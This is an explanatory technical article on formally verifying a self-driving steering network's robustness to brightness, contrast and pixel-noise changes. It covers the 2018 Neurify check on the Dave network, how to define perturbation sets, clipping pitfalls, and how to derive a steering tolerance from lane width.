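# Formal safety checks on a self-driving steering network under changes of brightness, contrast and pixel noise

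## The steering network and the question put to it

A steering network is a convolutional neural network that takes one camera image and outputs one steering angle. Engineers train such networks on recordings of human driving. They don't write the rules that turn pixels into an angle, so nobody can read those rules off the finished network to see whether they still hold at dusk. A formal check is an attempt to prove, by computing with the network's weights, that the angle stays within a given limit for every image in a defined set, such as all versions of one frame brightened or darkened by up to a fixed amount. Researchers call this neural network verification, and a program that does it a verifier. In 2018 a group at Columbia University ran a verifier named Neurify on a steering network named Dave, which had over 10,000 of the units that make checking hard. No one had published a formal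 proof about that network before.

### From pixels to an angle

Learned steering goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN showed that a small neural network could steer a car on public roads. *DeepPicar* (2017) traces later work through DAVE, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA in the early 2000s, to DAVE-2, which the chip maker NVIDIA built a decade later. DAVE drove a radio-controlled car and crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. DAVE-2 did much better. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) reported that it steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. They had no methods to verify the network's robustness, and closed by asking for them.

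Their training data came from about 72 hours of driving and paired single video frames with the human driver's steering at that moment. Training adjusted the weights to minimise the mean squared error between the network's command and the human's. Strictly, the output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, but it serves the same purpose as an angle. It passes smoothly through zero when the car drives straight, where r would be infinite. NVIDIA later called the system PilotNet, and *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes the same nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional and three fully connected.

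A convolutional layer lays a small block of weights, the kernel, over one patch of the image. It multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get one number. The kernel then moves to the next patch and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel, and a layer with 24 kernels produces 24 channels. The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves each time, so a larger stride gives a smaller grid. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer.

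Each sum passes through a ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. This change of slope at zero causes nearly all the difficulty of verification. Without ReLUs or something like them, the network would reduce to one weighted sum of the pixels, and its largest and smallest outputs over a set of images would be easy to find.

The steering network is a regression model whose last layer outputs a single number, the steering angle. In a road-sign classifier, a changed label is an obvious failure, and the labels are already defined by the network. A steering angle changes a little whenever the pixels change a little, and *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) points out that there is usually no single correct angle for an image. Someone therefore has to decide how large a change in angle counts as a failure.

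### Counting the ReLUs

In verification, the usual measure of a network's size is its number of ReLUs, which can be calculated from the kernels and strides. A kernel of width k moving with stride s across n pixels has ⌊(n − k)/s⌋ + 1 positions, and each position in each channel has its own ReLU.

The Dave network of 2018 takes a 100 × 100 image with three colour values per pixel. According to Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, it has two convolutional layers, both with 5 × 5 kernels and stride 5. In the first layer the kernel fits into (100 − 5)/5 + 1 = 20 positions each way, and in the second into (20 − 5)/5 + 1 = 4. NVIDIA's published design takes a 66 × 200 image and uses stride 2 in its first three convolutional layers and stride 1 in the other two. With a ReLU at every unit before the output, the two counts are these:

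| Layer | Dave network of 2018 | ReLUs | NVIDIA's design | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 24 channels of 20 × 20 | 9,600 | 24 channels of 31 × 98 | 72,912 |
| Convolution 2 | 36 channels of 4 × 4 | 576 | 36 channels of 14 × 47 | 23,688 |
| Convolution 3 | none | | 48 channels of 5 × 22 | 5,280 |
| Convolution 4 | none | | 64 channels of 3 × 20 | 3,840 |
| Convolution 5 | none | | 64 channels of 1 × 18 | 1,152 |
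| Fully connected | 100 units | 100 | 100, 50 and 10 units | 160 |
| Total | | 10,276 | | 107,032 |

(Wang and colleagues list a last layer of ten units in one place and a single regression output in another. Their total of 10,276 fits only if the last layer has no ReLUs.)

NVIDIA's network has ten times as many ReLUs as Dave, although its input image holds only about a third more numbers. Most of the difference comes from the stride. Dave's 5 × 5 kernel moves five pixels at a time, so the patches it reads never overlap, while NVIDIA's moves two pixels at a time and reads many overlapping patches. Wang and colleagues describe Dave as similar to DAVE-2, and its accuracy is close to that of other networks of the type, but a verifier has far fewer ReLUs to handle.

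Papers on testing count neurons differently. Tian and colleagues treat a whole channel as one neuron, and the figure of 1,560 neurons given elsewhere for a full copy of DAVE-2 seems to follow the same convention. That figure is therefore not evidence that the copy is smaller than Dave.

### What tests found in 2017

Interest in proving these networks safe grew out of testing them. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained three networks of the DAVE-2 type on driving data from a competition run by the online school Udacity. Their program brightened or darkened a real frame by changing every pixel by the same amount until one network disagreed with the others. It used the networks' gradients to choose the direction of the change. From 2,000 starting frames, it found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 such images for the three networks. In their first example, a network correctly turns left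 on the original frame but turns right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

The near-total success rate needs careful interpretation. A disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but not which one. The method as described also limits the shift only by the valid range of pixel values, so even an almost black frame would count.

Tian and colleagues instead used fixed steps, raising brightness by 10 to 100 units and multiplying contrast by 1.2 to 3.0. They tested three high-placed entries from the Udacity competition and flagged an image when the squared error against the human's steering exceeded five times the model's average on the original images. Brightness changes produced 97 flagged cases in the model called Chauffeur, 32 in Epoch and 15 in Rambo, while contrast changes produced 31, 12 and none. Only Epoch computes the steering angle from a single frame; the other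 two also use earlier frames. These counts cannot serve as failure rates, because the researchers kept only those changes at which a model's average error stayed close to its original value. The total therefore omits the settings that increased a model's error most. It also includes some false alarms. The team reviewed the 330 cases from simple changes such as blur, brightness and shifts, and judged 27 harmless.

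Still, two different methods had found that changes in lighting that should not affect the steering often did. Neither method could prove that a given network was free of the problem, as both teams acknowledged.

### The property

A guarantee needs an exact statement to be a guarantee of. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, a tool that translates problems between verifiers, give the general form. A property consists of a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and it holds if every input that meets the first leads to an output that meets the second. For a steering network f and an original frame x₀, this becomes

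$$\text{for every } x \in S(x_0): \quad |f(x) - f(x_0)| \le \tau .$$

Here S(x₀) is the perturbation set, the set of altered images built around x₀, and τ is the steering tolerance, the largest change in angle the property allows. Shriver and colleagues call this a reachability property because it limits the values the output can reach. They use the term "robustness property" for one that requires the class to stay the same.

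The formula has two limits. First, it compares the network's outputs with its own output f(x₀), not with the correct steering. A network that steers into a ditch on x₀ satisfies the property if it steers the same way at every brightness, and so does a network that outputs "straight ahead" for every image. Second, the formula covers only one frame, so a proof for a frame from a sunny motorway implies nothing about the next frame or one from a tunnel.

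### Tests, proofs and verdicts

A test runs the network on chosen images, while a proof has to cover the whole set. How much a proof adds depends on the set. If pixels take whole-number values, a brightness shift of up to 100 units either way gives only 201 images. An engineer could run them all, and a proof would add the shifts between whole steps. L-infinity noise, which changes each pixel independently by at most a given amount, can produce too many images to run. Dave's input has 30,000 values, and if each may go down by one unit, stay the same or go up by one, there are 3 to the power of 30,000 images, a number with more than 14,000 digits.

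Even a strong gradient-based attack can miss many violations. Wang and colleagues ran one on 60 properties of handwritten-digit classifiers for which Neurify had found a violation. With 20 random starting points, the attack found 47% of the violations, so an engineer who relied on it would have seen no failure in the rest.

A verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- *Safe*: the verifier has proved the property.
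- *Violated*: the verifier has found a counterexample, an image in the set for which the angle leaves the tolerance.
- *Timeout*: the verifier has decided nothing in the time allowed, which was one hour per property in the 2018 check.

Many tools print "unsat" for safe and "sat" for violated, which confuses newcomers. The verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists.

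A violated verdict is easy to confirm by running the network on the counterexample image and checking the steering angle. A safe verdict depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier also decides every case if it has enough time, while an incomplete one may fail to prove a true property however long it runs.

A verifier that is sound in theory can still give wrong answers because computers round numbers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the best known of the early verifiers, state that their safeguards against rounding error raise confidence without guaranteeing soundness. Wang and colleagues later saw Reluplex return false counterexamples for two safe networks because of a rounding bug. Such errors are harmless because running the network on the counterexample exposes them, but a false verdict of "safe"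 would go undetected. Neurify rounds the ends of every computed range outward, so rounding can widen a range but never narrow it.

### Why exact checking is hard

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative, and it is linear in each state. If the state of every ReLU were known, the network would reduce to a weighted sum. Many ReLUs stay in one state over a whole perturbation set. The rest are called unstable, because their input can be either negative or positive within the set. With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ cases to examine. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting every unstable ReLU into its two states yields the exact answer, but just 100 of them can produce up to about 10³⁰ cases.

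One might suspect that a better method avoids the doubling. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. This puts it in a large family of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, but for which no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. Their proof turns a standard member of the family, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three true-or-false statements hold. Let inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, and give each clause one ReLU that computes

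$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).$$

This is 1 if any of the three q's is 1, and 0 if none is. A last unit adds up the y's. Asking whether that sum can reach the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every 3-SAT formula. (Further ReLUs deal with inputs that lie between 0 and 1.)

The result concerns the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, and splits a ReLU only when other repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. They applied Reluplex to 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. An earlier campaign had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters,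 but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points. Reluplex proved several properties, though one took more than four days of computing over 41 networks and timed out on four more.

In 2017 this was a large step, since earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. But Reluplex was still far from able to handle a steering network. It does not support convolutional layers, as Shriver and colleagues note, and *Conv-Reluplex*, a verification framework for convolutional networks, did not appear until 2026. ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues published earlier in 2018, dropped the solver and computed output ranges directly, halving an input's range whenever the result was too loose. This works well with five inputs, but ReluVal ran out of time on the larger perturbation sets for 784-pixel handwritten digits,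 and Dave has 30,000 input values.

Neurify addresses this gap by trying to prove when steering networks will not fail under changed light. Two of its developers, Kexin Pei and Suman Jana, had also worked on both of the 2017 testing tools that found such failures. Neurify splits ReLUs, whereas ReluVal split inputs, and it produced a definite result for roughly three quarters of the properties its developers checked on Dave.

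## Writing brightness, contrast and noise as sets of images

A formal check covers only the images in the perturbation set S(x₀), so an engineer has to write that set as a formula before running a verifier. The phrase "up to 10 units brighter" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether all pixels brighten by the same amount, what happens to a pixel that is already white, or which scale the 10 is on. Different answers give different sets, and sometimes opposite verdicts on the same network and frame.

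In the formulas below, x₀ is the original frame and x₀,ᵢ is its i-th pixel value. Dave's input has 30,000 such values. They run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), except where the text gives the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files.

### Noise

L-infinity noise lets each pixel value move independently by at most ε:

$$S_\infty(x_0)=\{\,x:\ |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

This is a box with 30,000 dimensions, and it takes 30,000 free numbers to pick one image out of it. L1 and L2 noise have just as many free numbers, but they limit the total change:

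$$\sum_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon \quad (L_1), \qquad \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x_{0,i})^2}\le\varepsilon \quad (L_2).$$

Under L1 noise, a single pixel value can change by ε, or all 30,000 can change by ε/30,000 each. Under L2 noise, all 30,000 can change by about ε/173 each, because the square root of 30,000 is about 173.

An ε is therefore hard to interpret without its norm. Raising every pixel value in a Dave frame by 10 on the 0–255 scale is a change of 10 in the L-infinity norm, about 1,732 in L2 and 300,000 in L1. Wang and colleagues also leave the square root out of the L2 limit, so their ε is the square of the usual one.

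Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, note that most verifiers take boxes as input, with one interval for each pixel value. The box around a frame contains slightly brighter and darker versions of that frame, but it also contains speckled images in which one pixel gets brighter while its neighbour gets darker. A proof has to cover all of these images.

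### Brightness and contrast

A brightness shift adds one number b to every pixel value, and contrast scaling multiplies every pixel value by one factor c:

$$S_{\text{bright}}(x_0)=\{\,x_0+b\mathbf{1}:\ |b|\le\beta\,\}, \qquad S_{\text{contrast}}(x_0)=\{\,c\,x_0:\ c_{\min}\le c\le c_{\max}\,\}.$$

Here **1** is an image with the value 1 everywhere. Each set has one free number, however large the image is.

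Multiplying by c also changes the overall brightness, so at c = 0.5 a frame becomes darker as well as flatter. Some papers therefore scale around a fixed value μ, which gives μ + c(x₀ − μ). *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) does this for an Airbus prototype, with μ set to a mean pixel value of 0.2585. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a method for checking image classifiers, uses (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε). This equals 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − ε), which is scaling around mid-grey by a factor of 1/(1 − ε).

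The two kinds of contrast differ by a brightness shift of (c − 1)μ. With μ = 0.4 and c = 1.5, plain scaling gives the same image as scaling around the mean and then adding 0.2.

Other changes in visibility fit the same mould. Paterson and colleagues model haze as (1 − ε)x₀ + εC, where C is the colour of the haze. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, blend a clear frame with a simulator's picture of the same view in fog, at night or in low sun:

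$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{cond}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

Each of these sets has the form x₀ + t·d, where t is the free number and d is a fixed direction, so it is a line segment in the space of all possible images.

| Change | Direction d | Free numbers on Dave's input |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | **1** | 1 |
| Contrast scaling | x₀ | 1 |
| Contrast scaling around μ | x₀ − μ**1** | 1 |
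| Haze | C − x₀ | 1 |
| Blend with a second picture | x_cond − x_clear | 1 |
| Brightness and contrast together | **1** and x₀ | 2 |
| L-infinity, L1 or L2 noise | a separate one for each pixel value | 30,000 |
| Noise and brightness together | as for noise, plus **1** | 30,001 |

The set for brightness and contrast consists of the images cx₀ + b**1**, with c and b each in its own range. This formula scales the image first and then shifts it. Reversing the order gives c(x₀ + b**1**), so with b up to 0.2 and c up to 1.5 the added constant can reach 0.3. It also multiplies c by b, which most verifiers can't handle because they support only linear operations on their inputs. Elboher and colleagues had the same problem with noise and contrast. They could combine noise with brightness by addition, but found no immediate way to combine it with contrast.

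### Two pixels and one neuron

Take an image with only two pixel values, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 before its ReLU. Under a common shift of b, its value is

$$(0.4+b)-(0.6+b)+0.1=-0.1 .$$

The shift cancels out, so the neuron stays at −0.1 and the ReLU stays inactive for every b from −0.2 to 0.2. Independent noise of up to 0.2 lets the first value range from 0.2 to 0.6 and the second from 0.4 to 0.8. The neuron can fall to 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.5 or rise to 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. The ReLU is now unstable, although no pixel value moves further than under the shift.

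Contrast behaves similarly. With c between 0.5 and 1.5, the neuron equals 0.1 − 0.2c, which runs from −0.2 to 0. The smallest box around the same images widens the range to −0.6 to 0.4. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen warn that replacing a brightness or contrast set with its enclosing box causes too many false alarms. This happens because the box lets each pixel vary independently of the others.

For any first-layer neuron with weights wᵢ, the largest movement in either direction is

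$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \ \text{ under noise}, \qquad \beta\,\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\Bigr| \ \text{ under a brightness shift.}$$

The effects of positive and negative weights partly cancel under a brightness shift, which changes every pixel equally, but can add up under noise, which can change each pixel separately. A kernel in Dave's first layer has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. If these were equal in size and random in sign, it would typically take a shift of about 9 units to change the neuron's value as much as noise of 1 unit could. Trained weights aren't random, but they nearly cancel in a kernel that detects edges, such as the edge of a lane marking.

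A large change controlled by one number can therefore be easier to verify than a small noise box. Elboher and colleagues measured the difference on the Airbus classifier, which has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes 32 × 32 grey images. They checked whether the predicted class could change for 1,097 images that stayed within the overall time limit. Under brightness shifts of up to 0.5, half of the full scale, the verifier proved that the class could not change for 958 images and found counterexamples for the other 139. Under noise of 0.05, it proved this for only 235, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 undecided.

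Paterson and colleagues found a similar gap. For six traffic-sign images and two small networks, they list the least noise and the least haze that changed the predicted class. The noise limits lie between 0.002 and 0.010, and the haze limits between 0.225 and 0.830. On one image, the first network also withstood less noise than the second (0.002 against 0.006) but more haze (0.623 against 0.525). Checking a network against noise is therefore a poor substitute for checking it against changes in visibility.

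### The brightness formula of 2018

In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues define the brightness set for Dave as X − ε ≤ X′ ≤ X + ε. Read pixel by pixel, this is the L-infinity box, so an engineer who repeats the check using the formula as printed will test noise rather than brightness. Their contrast formulas, εX ≤ X′ ≤ X and X ≤ X′ ≤ εX, have the same problem.

They almost certainly meant the same shift for every pixel. Their text distinguishes brightness and contrast from "arbitrary perturbations" and cites *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which describes a tool named VeriVis. In that paper, a brightness change adds one constant to every pixel value, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel value by one constant. Tian and colleagues use the same definitions, and their brightness steps of 10 to 100 match the range in the 2018 table.

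The method also suggests that brightness is a common shift of all pixel values. Wang and colleagues bisect all the inputs "simultaneously", into one half where every pixel value goes up and one where every value goes down. If the pixels could vary independently, the images would form a box, and these halves would not cover it. With two pixels, the box has four quarters, and the split would omit the two in which one value rises while the other falls. A common shift produces no such images, so the two halves cover the whole set.

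The results are the strongest evidence that brightness shifts every pixel by the same amount. At ε = 10, Neurify found a violation for all ten frames under noise and proved all ten safe under brightness. These verdicts would contradict each other if the noise and brightness formulas described the same box. The contrast results alone wouldn't settle the question, since a factor of 0.99 moves even a white pixel by only 2.55 units out of 255. Still, Wang and colleagues never write out X′ = X + b, so the common shift remains an inference.

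### A layer in front of the network

Most verifiers expect a box, and a brightness set is a line. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, offer a simple way around this, in a tool named Semantify-NN. They place an extra layer, which they call a semantic perturbation layer, in front of the network. Its inputs are the free numbers and its outputs are the pixel values. For brightness and contrast together, the layer computes

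$$z_i = x_{0,i}\,c + b .$$

The original frame is now part of the layer's weights, and the layer's only inputs are c and b. The steering network itself doesn't change. The extended network has two inputs where Dave has 30,000, and its allowed inputs form a two-dimensional box, so any verifier that handles noise boxes can check it.

Elboher and colleagues instead keep the original pixel values as fixed inputs to their brightness layer and add one more input for b. The same extended network then works for every frame, and widening the intervals around the pixel values adds noise. For contrast they need a new network for each frame, because the frame's pixel values act as weights.

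Clipping fits into the layer as well, because two ReLUs can do it:

$$\min(\max(z,0),1)=\max(0,z)-\max(0,z-1).$$

For Dave, this adds 60,000 ReLUs to a network that has 10,276. They add less difficulty than their number suggests, because a ReLU in this layer is unstable only if its pixel value crosses black or white somewhere within the range. For example, the ReLU for a pixel value of 0.5 stays stable until the shift reaches 0.5.

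However, clipping can make a brightness set harder to verify. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier certifies a set in a single pass, using linear bounds on each unit, the certificate also covers every weighted average of the images in the set. A straight segment already contains these averages, but a clipped brightness set bends wherever a pixel value reaches white or black. The verifier then has to certify images outside the set as well, and it may fail because of them.

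On a small traffic-sign classifier, Mohapatra and colleagues measured the average change in lightness (a colour measure close to brightness) that they could certify. It was 0.005 with a box that gave each pixel value its own interval, 0.134 with the new layer, and 0.332 when they also divided the range into parts. A grid search found failures at 0.365 on average, so little room for improvement remained. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen caution that for deep networks and large ranges, analysis with the layer alone still takes too long or becomes too loose.

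VeriVis runs the network on every distinct 8-bit image in the set instead of using a verifier. This takes at most 511 brightness shifts, or 256 × 256 = 65,536 contrast factors. Mohapatra and colleagues object that the images produced by a continuous change can't all be listed. Each is right about a different kind of change, since VeriVis covers changes that software makes to a stored 8-bit image, whereas the light reaching the camera changes continuously.

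In practice, testing and proof can give similar results. Paterson and colleagues compared the two for haze on 30 images and got the same limit every time. But testing every image takes much more computation when there is a second free number, since trying every contrast factor with every shift would require up to 33 million images per frame.

### Clipping at black and white

No camera can record a value above white, so real brightening clips pixel values at white. Clipping hardly matters for a noise box, because the clipped box lies inside the unclipped one. A proof for the unclipped box therefore still holds, and the only drawback is an occasional counterexample with impossible pixel values.

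For a brightness shift, leaving out the clipping can make a verdict of "safe" wrong. Shifting the earlier pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 by 0.6 without clipping gives 1.0 and 1.2, and the neuron stays at −0.1. A camera would record both pixels as 1.0, which puts the neuron at 0.1 and switches its ReLU on. This clipped image isn't on the unclipped line, so a proof for that line doesn't cover it.

The formulas of Elboher and colleagues don't clip pixel values, so a brightness shift of −0.5 takes their mean pixel value from 0.2585 to about −0.24. As written, their 958 proofs at that strength partly concern images that no camera produces, and they don't strictly cover the clipped images that a camera would produce. The gap between the brightness and noise results is so wide that it would probably remain with clipping, but the exact count might change.

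An engineer can catch the error by computing the smallest and largest pixel values at both ends of the range. When the verdict is "violated", the engineer can also save the counterexample as an ordinary image file, reload it and rerun the network. If the failure disappears, it came from impossible pixel values. A wrong "safe" verdict is harder to notice, and the best test is to run the network on properly clipped images across the range. If any steering angle falls outside the certified bounds, the formula does not match the images the camera produces. Haze and the blends of Ghalan and colleagues avoid the problem because a mixture of two valid images always has valid pixel values.

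### Scale, normalisation and cropping

A shift of 10 on the 0–255 scale is 0.039 on the 0–1 scale. If an engineer applies ±10 to a network that expects values from 0 to 1, the set contains absurd images and nearly every verdict will be "violated" or "timeout", which somebody will investigate. Applying ±0.039 to a network that expects 0 to 255 is more dangerous, because it changes almost nothing, so every property passes quickly and the results look excellent. Viewing the two end images of the set exposes both mistakes. Another good control is a strong shift that already fails in an ordinary test, since the verifier must not return "safe" for a set that contains it.

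Many networks first map pixel values to a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means mid-grey. Multiplying by c after this step scales around mid-grey, while multiplying before it scales around black. If the red, green and blue values are divided by different constants, adding the same shift to all three afterwards changes the original colours unequally and tints the "brighter" frame. Some software subtracts each image's own mean, which cancels any unclipped brightness shift applied before that step. The property then holds trivially, which shows up as a computed steering range of zero width at every strength.

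Cropping and shrinking an image are linear operations. Ghalan and colleagues point out that blending two full-size pictures and then shrinking the result gives the same image as blending the two small ones. A plain brightness shift also gives the same result before or after shrinking, but the order can matter once values are clipped at 1.0. Suppose shrinking averages two neighbouring values, 0.9 and 0.3, and the shift is 0.2. Shifting and clipping first gives 1.0 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Averaging first gives 0.6, which the shift raises to 0.8.

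The result of scaling around the image's mean also depends on the crop. If the full frame with its bright sky has a mean of 0.55 and the cropped road has a mean of 0.35, then at c = 1.5 the two versions differ by a constant 0.1, which is a brightness shift. The remedy for all these cases is to make the change on a full-size camera frame, pass it through the vehicle's software, and compare the result value by value with the image from the formula.

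Published strengths need the same care. "Contrast 0.2" has a different meaning in each of four papers:

| Definition | Range of c | Value that stays fixed | Where a pixel value of 0.6 can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, read as a common factor | 0.2 to 1 | 0 | 0.12 to 0.60 |
| Mohapatra and colleagues | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| Elboher and colleagues | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2585 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
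| Paterson and colleagues | 1 to 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.600 to 0.625 |

The ends of the range are also a choice. Tian and colleagues only raised brightness and contrast in their tests, so a proof over the same range would leave out dusk. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) strengthened each change until they could no longer make out the scene, then set the upper limit one level below that. This is a sensible way to decide what a driving system ought to handle, but it does not show how often such frames occur.

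### Exposure and gamma

Adding a constant is a crude model of a change in light. It turns black areas grey, as haze does. A longer exposure multiplies the light that reaches the sensor and leaves black areas black. Cameras then compress the result by storing roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so doubling the light multiplies every pixel value by 2^(1/2.2), or about 1.37, until the value clips. A change of exposure is therefore much closer to what these papers call contrast scaling than to what they call brightness.

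The choice affects the result even in the two-pixel example. Doubling the light changes the pixels from 0.4 and 0.6 to about 0.55 and 0.82, which moves the neuron's value from −0.1 to −0.17. Adding the same amount to both pixels would leave it at −0.1.

A gamma adjustment raises each pixel value to a power g. It leaves black and white unchanged and shifts the tones in between, so at g = 0.5 a dark value of 0.04 becomes 0.2, while a bright value of 0.81 becomes only 0.9. The only free number is still g, but the images now lie on a curve, which a layer of ReLUs can't reproduce exactly. The approach of Mohapatra and colleagues still works because the verifier needs only straight-line upper and lower limits on each function in the layer. Those limits are loose over a wide range of g, so the range must be divided into smaller ones.

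An engineer can find out which formula fits a camera by photographing a fixed scene under two light levels and plotting each pixel's new value against its old one. A brightness shift gives a line with a slope of 1, contrast scaling gives a line through the origin, and gamma gives a curve that leaves black and white unchanged. A good fit is necessary but may not be enough. Ghalan and colleagues abandoned a fog formula that matched the simulator's images fairly well, because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog.

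## Choosing how much steering change to allow

The perturbation set determines which images a check covers. For the output condition, |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ τ, the engineer also chooses the angle to compare with and the steering tolerance τ. Published tolerances range from 0.84 to 30 degrees. The 30 degrees almost certainly refer to the steering wheel and the 0.84 degrees to the road wheels, which would explain much of the difference.

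### The angle to compare with

With the network's own output f(x₀) as the reference, a network that steers badly can pass. The alternative is to compare with the true angle y, which in practice means the angle a human driver held when the camera took the frame:

$$|f(x)-y|\le\tau .$$

Suppose the tolerance is 10 degrees, the human drove straight ahead, and the network steers 8 degrees left on the clean frame. If the tolerance is measured from the network's own clean-frame output, the network may steer anywhere from 18 degrees left to 2 degrees right. If it is measured from the human's steering, the network may steer up to 10 degrees either way. If a darker image shifts the steering another 5 degrees left, to 13 degrees left, the network passes the first check but fails the second. If the darker image instead shifts it 15 degrees right, to 7 degrees right, the network passes the second check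 but fails the first, even though it now steers slightly closer to the human than it did on the clean frame.

If the network's error on the clean frame already exceeds τ, the condition that uses the human's angle fails even with no change in brightness. The verdict is then "violated", but it doesn't show how lighting affects the steering. Running the network once on the clean frame is enough to catch this.

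Ghalan and colleagues use the network's own output on the clear frame as a reference, not as ground truth. They reason that ordinary drives in clear conditions already measure how well the network steers, so the proof can be limited to what fog or darkness adds. If the network's steering error on the clear frame is e, a proof with tolerance τ guarantees an error of at most τ + e on every image in the set. Ghalan and colleagues note that the proof is trivial for the clear condition, because the deviation there is zero by construction.

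*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), which describes how to rewrite large networks so that verifiers can handle them, uses the human driver's steering angle as the reference instead of the network's own output. The aim was to make the property independent of any one network, since using each rewritten version's own output would give each a different target. The paper presents this choice as a departure from Neurify. That suggests the "original steering angle" in the work of Wang and colleagues means the network's own output, though the phrase could also mean the recorded human angle.

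A human driver's steering angle is a noisy target because drivers wander within a lane and correct themselves. A useless network can also pass if the tolerance is wide. With τ at 30 degrees, a network that always outputs "straight ahead" passes on every frame where the human turned the wheel by less than 30 degrees.

### Which wheel the 30 degrees refer to

Wang and colleagues allowed a deviation of less than 30 degrees and gave no reason for the figure. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* reduced the limit to 10 degrees as more realistic, also without a derivation. How strict either limit is depends on whether it applies to the steering wheel or the front wheels. The front wheels turn much less than the steering wheel, by a factor called the steering ratio, which is constant for each vehicle. At a ratio of 15 to 1, 30 degrees at the steering wheel is 2 degrees at the front wheels.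 *SSIL* (2023), a method for training driving networks without recorded steering labels, computes the front-wheel angle from the car's turning radius and multiplies it by this ratio to get the steering-wheel angle.

The Dave network learned from recordings that Udacity published, so the unit of the steering values in those recordings matters. The GitHub project *self driving* lists the contents of one recording and reads the steering from a field named SteeringWheelAngle. The message definition, *SteeringReport* from ROS (a widely used software framework for robots), gives that field in radians. Dataspeed's *DbwNode.cpp*, the driver software for this kind of message, divides the value by a default steering ratio of 14.8 before it computes how fast the car is turning, which implies that the field holds the angle of the steering wheel rather than that of the road wheels.

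The recording in that project comes from a different Udacity challenge than the steering data, but *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) also describes Udacity's labels as steering-wheel angles. It plots them in radians, from −1 to 1. Since 30 degrees is 0.52 radians, a tolerance of 30 degrees either way spans just over half of the plotted range.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how they converted their network's output to degrees. Unless they rescaled the labels, the network returns a steering-wheel angle, so their tolerance is about 2 degrees at the road wheels.

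### From the width of the lane to an angle

Ghalan and colleagues started from what the car must not do, which is leave its lane. Their simulated lane is 3.500 m wide and their car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 m wide including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has

$$\frac{3.500-2.164}{2}=0.668\ \text{m}$$

of room on each side. To turn this distance into an angle they used the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and assumes that the tyres don't slip sideways.

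In this model, a car with speed v and wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) changes its heading at a rate of (v/L) tan d when its front wheels are turned by d. For small angles in radians, tan d is nearly equal to d. If d is a constant steering error, the heading is wrong by vdt/L after t seconds. The car then moves sideways at v times that heading error, and adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives

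$$y=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{2Ly}{v^2T^2}.$$

With y = 0.668 m, L = 3.005 m, v = 8.94 m/s and T = 1.85 s, the largest steady error is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees at the road wheels. The networks in the study output steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance in that unit is 0.0120.

The speed of 8.94 m/s is 20 miles per hour, which Ghalan and colleagues also used on their highway route. The tolerance falls with the square of the speed, so at 40 miles per hour with the same T it would be 0.21 degrees. Lane width has a smaller effect. In a lane 3.0 m wide, the tolerance at 20 miles per hour would be 0.53 degrees.

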